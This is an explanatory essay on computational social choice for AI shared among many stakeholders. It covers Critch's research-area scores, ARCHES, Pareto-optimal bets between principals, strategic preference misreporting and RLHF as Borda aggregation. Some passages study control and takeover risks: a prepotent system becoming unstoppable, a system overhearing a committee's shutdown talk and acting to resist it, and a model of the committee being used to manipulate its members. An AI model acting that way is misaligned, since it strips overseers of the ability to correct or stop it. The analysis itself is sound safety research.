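# Computational social choice and powerful AI with many stakeholders

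## Critch's 2020 case for computational social choice

Computational social choice is the study of algorithms that make group decisions from individual preferences, judgments or behaviour. It is a branch of social choice theory, which List (2013) describes in *Social choice theory* as a cluster of models and results about combining individual inputs, such as votes or judgments, into collective outputs. Most of that theory concerns elections, committees and economic policy. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2020) argued that humanity will also need it to keep powerful AI accountable.

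When an AI system has one user, it may be very hard to work out what that user wants and get the system to do it, but the user can settle any dispute about what the system should have done. Nobody can settle disputes this way when the system has many stakeholders, meaning people, companies, states or other groups whose interests it affects or who have a say in running it. Stakeholders may want incompatible things, so even a perfect model of what each one wants would not determine what the system should do. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car. Its occupants want to travel fast, but almost everyone else would be better off if it went slower and used less energy. One study that Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers program the car. A car that learns its driving style from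 its occupants may suit them very well, but other people have no say in how it drives.

### Rankings, rules and cycles

The standard model starts with a list of options and each person's ranking of them. An aggregation rule is a procedure that maps those rankings to one collective ranking or choice. A modest requirement for such a rule is unanimity, which means that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should place it higher. Another natural idea is to compare the options two at a time by majority vote. An option that beats every other option in these votes is called a Condorcet winner. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 that there may not be one.

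*Arrow's Theorem* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with three rankings that could belong to three stakeholders choosing policy A, B or C for an AI system they share. The first stakeholder ranks the policies A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy the system follows, a majority would prefer a particular other one. Requiring unanimity doesn't settle the choice, because there is no pair of policies that all three rank the same way. Voting on one pair and then putting the winner against the remaining policy doesn't help either, because whoever sets the order picks the policy. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B.

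Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimity, having no dictator, and ordering any two options only by how people rank those two. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more options, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any rule that picks a winner without using chance, has no dictator, and lets every option win under some set of votes. Some rules never reward misreporting, but the examples in Nisarg Shah's University of Toronto lecture slides are a dictatorship and a rule under which the same option wins however people vote.

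People can still share an AI system despite both theorems, but whoever designs the rule must give up a condition. The mathematics doesn't determine which condition they should give up. Arrow called his conditions value judgments.

### What alignment leaves out

Critch published his argument on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for people who work on alignment, and admitted some trepidation about doing so. He defined alignment as getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants, and existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally serious as human extinction. Many people on such sites used the two terms almost interchangeably, which Critch thought was a mistake. He attributed about half his motivation for writing to the worry that progress in alignment would not be enough for existential safety.

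He sorts research areas by the simplest arrangement of humans and AI systems to which they apply, with the humans first. Single/single means one human with one AI, and this is the case on which alignment work usually concentrates. Multi/single means many humans with one AI, and Critch puts computational social choice here. Multi/multi means many humans with many AIs. He expects the existential risks that are hardest to resolve to come from interactions among many agents, and he regards an understanding of single/single cases as a good first step towards dealing with them. (His scheme also has a single/multi category, and zero/single and zero/multi for research with no humans in the picture, such as training software agents to play against each other.)

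Part of the difficulty is that when an operation is repeated many times, a failure rate too low for any single user to notice can be alarming for a whole society. Critch asks readers to imagine an operation, such as a person delegating a task to an AI system, that happens a million times, and any instance of which could cause a disaster. To be just 55% sure that none of them does, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each, assuming the instances are independent (0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55).

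Many alignment researchers might agree with Critch up to this point. But he also holds that contributions to alignment are generally unhelpful to existential safety, because they let companies deploy powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. He considers two ways alignment might still help. It could serve as a metaphor for steering the worldwide effects of AI, but he thinks the metaphor hides the complications of many agents interacting. Or people could use aligned AI to govern dangerous technology directly, which he says amounts to taking over the world in the name of safety. He compares his position to his conclusion in 2011 that deep learning would take off and that somebody would then have to make it safe. In 2020 he had the same feeling that alignment would take off and create a need for what he calls "AI civility", which many alignment researchers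 thought redundant or premature.

### The scores

Critch gave ten existing research areas marks out of ten. Helpfulness to existential safety takes in whatever use people are likely to make of the research, harmful uses included. Educational value is what a researcher concerned with existential safety stands to learn from the area. Neglect is a matter of how much technical progress the area has made relative to how much he thinks it needs, so an area can be fashionable and neglected at once. The neglect marks for 2030 are a forecast. These are the marks as Critch published them:

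| Research area | Humans/AIs | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
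| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Computational social choice scores well but does not rank first on any single measure. Interpretability, which aims to make AI systems' reasoning understandable to people, and accountability, which aims to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what machine learning systems do, both scored higher for helpfulness, with 8 each. Critch also rated these two areas, along with agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they decide, as more neglected in 2020 than computational social choice. If one adds the scores for helpfulness and educational value, which Critch does not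 do, computational social choice ties with interpretability for first place. Accountability has a lower total because there was so little technical work to learn from.

Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he essentially did not defer to other researchers. He gives no procedure for reproducing the scores. They are a useful record of what he believed, but the case for computational social choice depends on the reasons he gives for them.

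### Governance demand

In Critch's account, a paper on voting rules could make extinction less likely through politics. He uses "governance demand" to mean social and political pressure on AI technology to have or avoid certain effects on society. His examples range from "AI technology should be fair" to "AI technology should not lead to human extinction", and he reads Twitter's civic integrity policy as the company's response to such a demand from its own employees and the surrounding society. A company that meets a governance demand also provides evidence that companies can meet it, which weakens any competitor's claim to the contrary.

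Critch argues that researchers can provide early evidence that a future requirement is technically achievable. They anticipate a demand that is likely to arise in the next 10 to 30 years and begin publishing methods for meeting it. Lawmakers and professional bodies usually want such evidence before they impose a requirement, so even partly working methods help to legitimize the demand. By legitimizing a demand, Critch means making it easier for everyone to know, and to know that others know, that it is likely to become a legal or professional standard. The methods also help companies meet the standard when it arrives. A large company can claim, sincerely or not, that a demand is unreasonable if the necessary techniques are ten years of research away. That claim is harder to make if the techniques are one year away, and harder still if they already exist. Critch insists that researchers must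 not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because people would soon stop trusting their assurances.

Critch illustrated the value of a first standard with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He thought the law was far from perfect, but once it existed, people could argue about how to amend it without first having to establish that Europe would regulate companies' use of data at all.

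The mechanism works to the extent that missing techniques hold back regulation. A better algorithm will help less where the obstacle is lobbying or rivalry between states. Critch claims only that "there often needs to be" some technical progress before a demand is politically viable, which allows for such cases.

In his view, research on fairness and interpretability responds to existing demands, whereas computational social choice addresses a demand that is still to come, which he calls "even more important". This seems slightly at odds with the table, where interpretability has the higher score for helpfulness. He does not explain the difference, but the extra point may reflect interpretability's other uses. For example, he thinks rival states may find it easier to make treaties about AI if they can partly understand each other's systems.

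### The forecast

The demand for computational social choice has not fully arrived, so Critch has to argue that it will. His forecast has several premises, and each could be false even if the others are true.

Critch expects developers to sell aligned AI widely. Once companies can build transformative AI that does what its individual user wants, he thinks they will face four kinds of pressure not to hoard it. Selling it brings in money, as well as information from buyers and users. Hoarding it looks antisocial. Sales also let society learn what the technology can do and adjust to it more smoothly, which gives opponents of hoarding a concrete moral argument. Finally, political elites will be happier if technical elites share what they have. Critch calls this outcome the "alignment revolution". He says he may be wrong about it, so he also welcomes research on aligning AI that stays in a few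 hands.

Society will then become too complex and too fast for people to monitor. With so many capable systems working for so many users, people will find it harder to keep up with important international developments and to hold the world economy accountable for keeping them happy and alive. Critch makes an exception for a world in which humanity works very hard to keep society's overall structure simple and legible.

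Algorithms will therefore have to hold other algorithms accountable. Critch writes of an "algorithmic government" for an "algorithmic society". He does not explain the link to social choice here, but one can infer it. A program that checks whether the combined behaviour of other programs is good for people needs a standard of what is good for them. People disagree about that, so someone has to turn their many views into one standard.

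Critch does not believe that current legal norms are developed enough to stably manage a global economy full of individually aligned AI. People could in principle agree to stop or slow the use of these systems until their institutions caught up. He also thinks current norms are much better than what many computer scientists would replace them with. He would like influence to move towards the researchers who best understand how hard it is to codify a society's values, and he thinks most of them work in or around computational social choice.

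Leaving the question to future AI would make its answers harder for people to check. A sufficiently capable system might well design a better collective decision rule than any human has, but people who had never worked on the problem themselves would struggle to judge whether the rule was reasonable. Baum gives a different reason not to leave the question to AI. Any process for deciding whose views count must begin by counting somebody's. For example, women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. On this argument, designers could not hand over the whole question even to a system they trusted completely.

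If the premises about wide sale, complexity and speed all hold, it is hard to see how people could do without some automated oversight. The premises give weaker support for computational social choice in particular. Critch's stated reason for singling out this field is that it does more than any other area of computer science to make researchers reflect on the global structure of society, and is the most mature in doing so. That is a reason to start there, but it does not show that the field's theorems will be the ones that matter. He also defines the field broadly, including algorithmic game theory and mechanism design, which is the design of rules that produce good results even when participants pursue their own interests. The forecast is much more believable for this broad field than for voting rules alone.

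### The algorithmic social contract

Critch hopes that the success or failure of such demands will gradually refine what he calls the algorithmic social contract, meaning the broadly agreeable principles, if there are any, that society expects algorithms to obey. He considered writing an article about it in 2018, but found that Iyad Rahwan had already made the point in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017). That paper begins with a human operator supervising a machine, as a pilot supervises an autopilot. This works because people agree on the goal, since everyone on board wants the plane to land safely. There is no such agreement about the goal of an algorithm that controls millions of cars or selects the news for millions of citizens. Society has to decide how much of one value to trade for another, such as privacy for security, and which groups will get the benefits and which will bear the harms.

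Computational social choice has a fairly small part in Rahwan's scheme. People have to articulate their values, and surveys are one way to collect these; he and his colleagues had gathered over 30 million decisions about dilemmas facing driverless cars. Somebody has to negotiate the trade-offs, and auditors, human or automated, have to check that the algorithms comply. Rahwan suggests social choice as a possible tool for the negotiation, along with an alternative based on the philosophy of John Rawls. In that alternative, the designer asks which rule people would accept if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. One proposal of this kind has the car choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

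Critch concedes that existing methods of computational social choice are "certainly far from" an adequate and complete version of the contract. Of the ten works he recommends from the field, two deal with groups that decide repeatedly over time, one with barriers to the manipulation of votes (the problem behind the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem), and two with justified representation, a standard for electing committees. If *n* people elect *k* members by marking the candidates they approve of, and a group of at least *n*/*k* voters all approve of the same candidate, then at least one voter in that group should approve of someone who is elected. The standard is exact enough for a program to apply, but it applies only once somebody has decided who the voters are and what they are voting on. Critch says that most work in the field has not been done with existential safety in mind, and he wants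 people who care about it to join and change that.

Critch recommends Seth Baum's paper to readers tempted to see social choice as a complete solution. Baum argues that society has many possible aggregate views rather than one, and that the view an AI system arrives at depends on whose views its designers include, how they measure those views and how they combine them. About a quarter of all people are under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone now alive, so leaving out either group may change the result a great deal. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) came to a similar view in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that designers who aggregate people's opinions still make moral judgments, but at a different point in the process and often where others cannot easily see them.

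## How sharing one AI among many stakeholders can fail

Critch's forecast concerns a society full of AI systems, but the trouble could start earlier, with one powerful system and a few owners who want different things from it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and David Krueger, then a machine learning researcher at the Montreal institute MILA, describe how that might happen. They cover 29 research directions that could reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and consider how work on each could also do harm. They explicitly decline to say which directions deserve priority, so the scores out of ten that Critch published the same year reflect only his own judgment.

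Their main concern is "prepotent" AI, meaning a system that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. No group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. Such a system need not be more intelligent than people in every way. A virus can kill a far more intelligent host by copying itself quickly, and an AI system might become unstoppable by replicating fast, doing superior scientific research, or persuading nations to give up control.

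Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. They chose this minimal standard because people with different values would argue endlessly about what it means for AI to be aligned with them all, whereas nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. The three stakeholders whose majority votes formed a cycle over policies A, B and C could still all rank last a fourth policy that kills everybody. Their unanimity would rule out that policy, but choosing among A, B and C would be as hard as before. People who agree that an outcome would be terrible may still disagree about how much risk of it to accept.

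### How joint control breaks down

A powerful system is unlikely to stay under one stakeholder's control for long. Outsiders will want a share of the control because the system affects them. Its creators may also fall out once they see what it can do, especially if they had doubted they would succeed and so never discussed how to use it. A team that had acted as one stakeholder then splits into factions, which may build competing systems.

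Races to develop AI have a similar cause. If two companies or states have no practical way to share control of one system, each can get a say in how the technology is first used only by developing it first. Both may understand the dangers and still move effort from safety to speed. One of Critch and Krueger's objectives for shared AI (Objective 7.2) is to make sharing easy and attractive enough to reduce this pressure. Designers could, for example, build a system that takes in the beliefs and values of several users.

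A stakeholder with sole control may also gamble with other people's lives, for example by accepting some risk of extinction to advance a political agenda that nobody else cares about. Objective 7.3 is to restrain such gambles by giving a second party a say. Both parties want to survive and only one wants the agenda, so survival counts twice in the joint decision. This works if the parties don't share the same reckless aims, but they would not restrain each other if both underestimated the same danger.

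Objective 7.4 concerns organizations of people and machines that exist mainly to protect the public from risks on this scale. Such an organization might watch for factories that could make a destructive new technology, or order dangerous AI systems to shut down. These powers would be very harmful in the wrong hands, so many states would demand a say in governing the organization. If they cannot agree on who governs it, nobody builds it. Humanity then either goes without the protection or gives up valuable activities that would be too dangerous without it.

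All of this depends on Objective 7.1, which is to make it easier for stakeholders to oversee AI together by exchanging reliable information and commitments. Members who hide their doubts or exaggerate their demands undermine any joint arrangement. But Critch and Krueger do not assume that more collaboration is safer. Institutions that depend on each other can fail together, and their operations can interfere with each other unexpectedly. They can also collude against the public. Competition law exists to prevent this, and it might forbid some schemes for sharing control. Committees are prone to groupthink, and responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody has the job of dealing with a danger everyone knows about.

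People may not need new technical methods to deal with these problems. For example, governments agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. On the other hand, Critch and Krueger mention the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms. They don't predict which precedent AI will follow, but argue that it is wise to prepare before the world becomes unstable.

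### Five directions and their side effects

Direction 21 is privacy for the committee that operates a system. A member who suspects that the system is misaligned may hesitate to propose a shutdown, because the others might refuse and the system might then find out and make shutdown harder. Ordinary security is the first defence. AI designers, unlike cryptographers, also design the adversary, so they could train the system to ignore any private discussion it overhears. But if the system never reacts to leaks, its behaviour won't alert the committee to them. If someone later disables the feature, the system could act on all the secrets it has overheard.

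In Direction 22, a system that can model how a committee deliberates could fill gaps in its instructions by predicting what a much longer meeting would have decided. The same model would also be useful for manipulating the committee.

Direction 23 is to help stakeholders settle disagreements about facts. Suppose two developers each believe that their approach is safer and likelier to succeed. If a trusted service could get them to agree on who would probably win a race, they might join forces instead and give the likely winner slightly more influence. In theory this could work well. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities must agree once their current estimates are common knowledge. Scott Aaronson later showed that such reasoners can come within a margin ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits of information, which is about 100 bits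 for a margin of 0.1. However, a service that puts agreement ahead of truth would encourage groupthink, and research on how people change their minds could help those who want to deceive them.

Real stakeholders may start from different probabilities, and then discussion may never bring them to agree. Direction 24 is to find plans they can all accept anyway. This approach too could be open to manipulation. It could also make people's beliefs less accurate over time, because those who can act together without settling who is right have less reason to find out.

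Direction 25 would give each stakeholder direct control over some part of a system's operation. A simple version is a program that runs only after several people enter their passwords. Two institutes that worry about each other's recklessness could also give each other some control over their use of the technology. But once a society depends on a system, anyone who can switch it off can make threats. Partners with doubts about the system might also stop it so often that it is no longer worth sharing.

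### Plans for people who disagree about the facts

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe mathematically the sort of plan that Direction 24 calls for. They call the stakeholders "principals" and look for Pareto-optimal plans, which means that no other plan is better for one principal without being worse for another. Each principal judges the plans by their own beliefs.

John Harsanyi had already analyzed the case where people agree about the facts. If two such people have utilities U₁ and U₂, every Pareto-optimal plan maximizes the expected value of a weighted sum, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, with fixed weights. The two can bargain over the weights once and then let the system maximize the sum.

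Sharing one AI can fail when its stakeholders disagree about the facts. Suppose Alice and Bob share a system that will award a prize worth 1, which it can split equally to give them 0.5 each. Alice is 90% sure that a sealed box contains a red ball, and Bob is 90% sure that the ball is green. If the system opens the box and gives the whole prize to whoever was right, Alice expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and so does Bob. Both therefore prefer this plan to an equal split, although one of them will get nothing.

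Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal system must multiply each principal's weight by the probability that this principal had given to what the system has observed. At every step it chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

Here P₁(observations) is the probability Alice originally assigned to everything the system has seen, given its actions so far. E₁[U₁] is the utility she expects from the action under consideration, according to her updated beliefs. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the ball is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so she gets the prize. If the two had always assigned the same probabilities to what the system sees, the probability factors would cancel out and leave Harsanyi's fixed weights.

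In this simple example, every division of the prize gets the same score, so a system with fixed equal weights could still choose the bet by luck if it broke the tie by the colour of the ball. Critch and Russell rule that out with an example about dividing a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either Alice or Bob and half a cake is worth 20, and they are again 90% sure of opposite colours. The bet is worth 27 to each of them, compared with 20 from a split, and Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can achieve it. The formula doesn't always lead to a bet. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, betting would be worth 18 to each, and a system with equal starting weights would split the cake.

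Small differences in forecasts compound over time. If Alice gives a probability of 0.6 to each of 20 successive observations and Bob gives 0.5, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. Bob's interests then count for very little, simply because he was a slightly worse forecaster. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, later built a simple agent with shifting weights and tested it in a simple environment.

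The proof assumes that the principals' beliefs are common knowledge among them and that they still disagree. It also leaves out anything they might do after they switch the system on. Critch (2017) lists more gaps in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a precursor he wrote alone. A plan that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee fairness. Principals may have better options elsewhere, or may want to trade information for influence. They may also misstate their beliefs and wishes to get better terms.

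### Whether the loser would keep the bargain

Bob has seen the red ball and now expects nothing from the plan. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts are useful only if the principals remain willing to uphold them at this point, and the theorem doesn't ensure that they will. Suppose Bob has a shutdown key of the kind in Direction 25. The key protects him from Alice's recklessness, but it also makes his promises less credible, because he can use it to insist on an equal split after all. If Alice would have done the same in his place, the "bet" was a split all along, worth 0.5 to each.

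One possible remedy is to bet less. If the winner takes 80% of the prize and the loser 20%, each expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 beforehand, and the loser has some reason to stay. Some betting may be necessary to get rivals to share an AI. Critch did the work mainly to prevent arms races between nations that could have shared an AI system. If two nations are each so confident of winning that they value going it alone at 0.6, equal shares worth 0.5 would tempt neither, but either version of the bet would tempt both.

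Economists have questioned whether an agreement like this should carry much weight. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem breaks down when people's beliefs differ, and two years later he traced the problem to "spurious unanimity". People sometimes all prefer an option only because their different tastes and different beliefs cancel out. Alice and Bob both want the bet, but for contradictory reasons, and at least one of them is wrong. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, by Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, discusses a stricter condition called no-betting Pareto, which also requires that there be some single belief under which everyone would favour the change. The bet fails this test because Alice does better than an equal split only if the chance of red is above one half, and Bob only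 if it is below.

Some conflicts of this kind might remain even if people shared the same beliefs. According to a theorem in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), a variant of the Pareto principle can clash with respect for people's tastes even when they all share the same set of probabilities because they are unsure which is right.

A designer who applied the no-betting condition would refuse Alice and Bob something they both want. That seems rather paternalistic when the prize is a cake, but much more reasonable when the prize is control of a powerful AI system and most of the people who stand to lose never agreed to bet.

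### Getting people to show what they want

In an assistance game, unlike the cases so far, the robot doesn't know at first what the person it is helping wants, and learns this from what the person does. The two have the same goal, so the person has good reason to teach the robot honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies the case of several people. The robot tries to maximize the sum of their rewards, but each person cares about their own reward, which gives them a reason to mislead the robot.

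A system might watch two office workers set the temperature and then keep the building at the average of their settings. Alice sets 18 degrees. Bob wants 22, but if he sets 22 he will get 20. If he sets 26, the average will be 22. If Alice exaggerates too, their settings will move further apart and the system will learn less and less about what either of them wants. Fickinger and colleagues found that a computer can quickly work out the best misleading demonstration against a widely used family of learning algorithms, which match the average features of the demonstrations. They also applied a version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem that allows for chance. It implies that the only methods that never reward such tactics are random mixtures of rules with just two possible outcomes and rules that leave the choice to one person, both of which are unattractive.

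Whether someone benefits from misleading an AI about their preferences depends on who else is teaching it. In an earlier paper of the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people who demonstrate their preferences to a robot by moving around a small grid. The first person liked two of the grid's three features. She did best by demonstrating honestly when the second person cared only about one of those two, but she did better by taking a misleading route when the second person cared only about the third.

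As a remedy, Fickinger and colleagues propose that the system learn from people in "collegial" settings, where they earn enough of the reward through their own work. Bob is less likely to set 26 degrees if he has to sit in the heat while the system learns. Their real-world example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. In under 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that the pranksters would not have done so if Tay had learned from their work accounts, where such messages would have had bad consequences for them.

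In the model, each person maximizes β × (reward from their own work) + (expected reward from the robot's work). If rewards are whole numbers, a misleading demonstration reduces the reward from the person's own work by at least 1, which lowers their total by at least β. If nobody can gain more than M from the robot's work, nobody benefits from lying once β exceeds M. But the paper defines M as the maximum for a single step. Over T steps the robot's work could be worth up to T × M, so longer tasks seem to need a correspondingly larger β. When rewards need not be whole numbers, the bound is M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best, because someone who is almost indifferent between the two loses almost nothing by lying.

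A modest β can still help. Suppose three people vote on three options and the system breaks ties at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one votes for her second choice and one for her third. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she switches to her second choice, it wins, and she gets 0.4. But if she votes by doing a piece of work that itself gives her the value of the option, with β = 1, voting honestly is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and switching is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that lying can then benefit a voter for only a ninth of the possible ways to value three options, down from a third.

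Watching people work honestly does not give the robot all the information it needs. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person will demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that rewards people for each option only the first time they choose it, so that they work their way down their rankings. They measured its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total and the total the procedure achieves. With *m* options, the distortion grows no faster than √(*m* log *m*).

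Fickinger and colleagues describe the problems they studied as fairly simple, and the collegial condition looks hardest to meet for the systems that worried Critch and Krueger. In one grid experiment, the strategic person had an incentive to be honest when β was above 100, meaning that her own work mattered to her over a hundred times as much as the robot's. The researchers also showed that when people put little enough weight on the learning phase, the old impossibility theorem applies again. The more powerful a shared system is, the smaller the part of people's rewards that comes from their own work, and a prepotent system would affect everyone far more than anything they did to teach it.

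## Training on human feedback as a voting rule

Critch expected the demand for computational social choice to grow over decades, but AI companies were already combining many people's preferences when they trained chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two outputs they prefer. The developer uses their answers to fit a reward model, which gives each output a single score, and then trains the language model to produce outputs that score well.

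Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that fitting one score to people who disagree already aggregates their preferences, and does so opaquely. Developers have to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers, whether or not they think about it. Conitzer and colleagues expect that making these decisions on principle would lead to a fairer system that misses fewer important facts and that more people accept. In their example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner from the same rankings: 4 voters rank the options A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A.

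*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), makes the argument more exact. Standard RLHF treats the people who give feedback as interchangeable, and their disagreements as noise around a shared right answer. This works well on tasks where people mostly agree. But if they have different values, there is no shared answer to recover, and training the reward model combines their preferences by a rule that nobody chose. The survey identifies this rule.

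### From comparisons to Borda scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring output y to output z depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

An output has a 50% chance of being chosen over one with an equal score, a 73% chance if its score is higher by 1 and an 88% chance if it is higher by 2. The developer looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. This means minimizing a loss, the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))) over all comparisons. When one output leads by 2, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if that output wins and 2.13 if it loses.

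Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give every output any score. A small increase in one output's score changes the loss in proportion to that output's average predicted win rate minus its average actual win rate. At the minimum of the loss, the two averages must therefore be equal for every output. An output with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, and thus a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores rank outputs by their average actual win rates, which are their Borda scores. In 1929, Ernst Zermelo published the central equation, which sets the two averages equal.

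Suppose 60% of people rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. These are the shares of people who prefer the output in each row to the output in each column:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A wins both of its majority contests, so it is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest Borda score. If each pair comes up equally often, the fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.3 for B and −1.2 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do. No set of three scores can reproduce all the win rates, and B's unanimous win over C outweighs its loss to A.

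One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda rule favours outputs that are broadly acceptable over outputs that some people love and others hate. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. A developer can also change the winner without meaning to. Many developers treat the minority's answers as noise, so they replace the answers for each pair of outputs with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. The scores then rank outputs by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first.

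Training can also turn a small lead into a large one. A common formula multiplies the probability of each output by e^(strength × score), where the strength controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At a strength of 10, B's lead of 0.3 multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about 20.

### Clones and paraphrases

Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Adding C, which everyone ranks below B, makes B the winner. Voting theorists call B and C clones because they are next to each other in every ranking. The Borda rule is well known to be sensitive to clones.

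Clones in this sense can be completely different answers. Halpern and colleagues are more concerned with outputs that are almost the same, such as two paraphrases. They use a definition by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, based on a measure of distance between outputs. A method is robust if adding an output very close to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and barely changes the other scores. If a small change in wording only slightly changes people's preferences, B and C would not count as near-duplicates, because everyone prefers B to C.

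Paraphrases can change the winner too. Suppose the language model produces three versions of A, two of B and one of C, and people are indifferent between versions of the same answer. Each version of A now wins 56% of its comparisons on average and each version of B wins 54%. Nobody's preferences have changed, but A comes first because C now makes up a smaller share of the outputs. In this example, B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the outputs that people compare.

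Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard reward learning is not robust to near-duplicates, and proposed giving less weight to outputs that are similar to many others. Three paraphrases of an answer would then have roughly the same combined influence as one answer. Whoever uses this method must choose how to measure the distance between outputs, and that choice determines which answers count as the same.

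### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda rule at least respects unanimity, but Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that reward models can violate it when they have to generalize. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so it cannot set each output's score independently. Ge and colleagues studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results.

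*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one voter. She strongly prefers accurate answers and slightly prefers long ones, with weights of 1 and 0.1. Answer Q is the baseline. Answer P is much longer (+1) and equally accurate. Answer R is very slightly more accurate (+0.01) and very slightly shorter (−0.01). She ranks them P, R, Q. If the size of the weights is limited, the reward model achieves the lowest loss by putting nearly all its weight on length, because it can then predict confidently that P beats both Q and R. It then scores R below Q, contrary to her preference, but the difference in scores is so small that the mistake barely increases the loss.

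With one consistent voter and no limit on the weights, the model could keep increasing its confidence until it got every pair right. When several voters disagree, their disagreement also limits the model's confidence, because a large gap between two scores increases the training loss whenever someone prefers the lower-scoring output. Under this limit, training prioritizes common comparisons and large differences, and the model may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees.

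More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward model is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a simple neural network with one hidden layer. Better data can help, because linear reward models respect unanimity if comparisons cover every direction in the space of features evenly and all have the same length, which is unlikely in real data. Even under these conditions, linear models may contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

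Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the voters are a few written principles than when they are a large group of people, who rarely agree unanimously. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses such principles, with a model judging outputs against a list. In that setting, a reward model could prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative.

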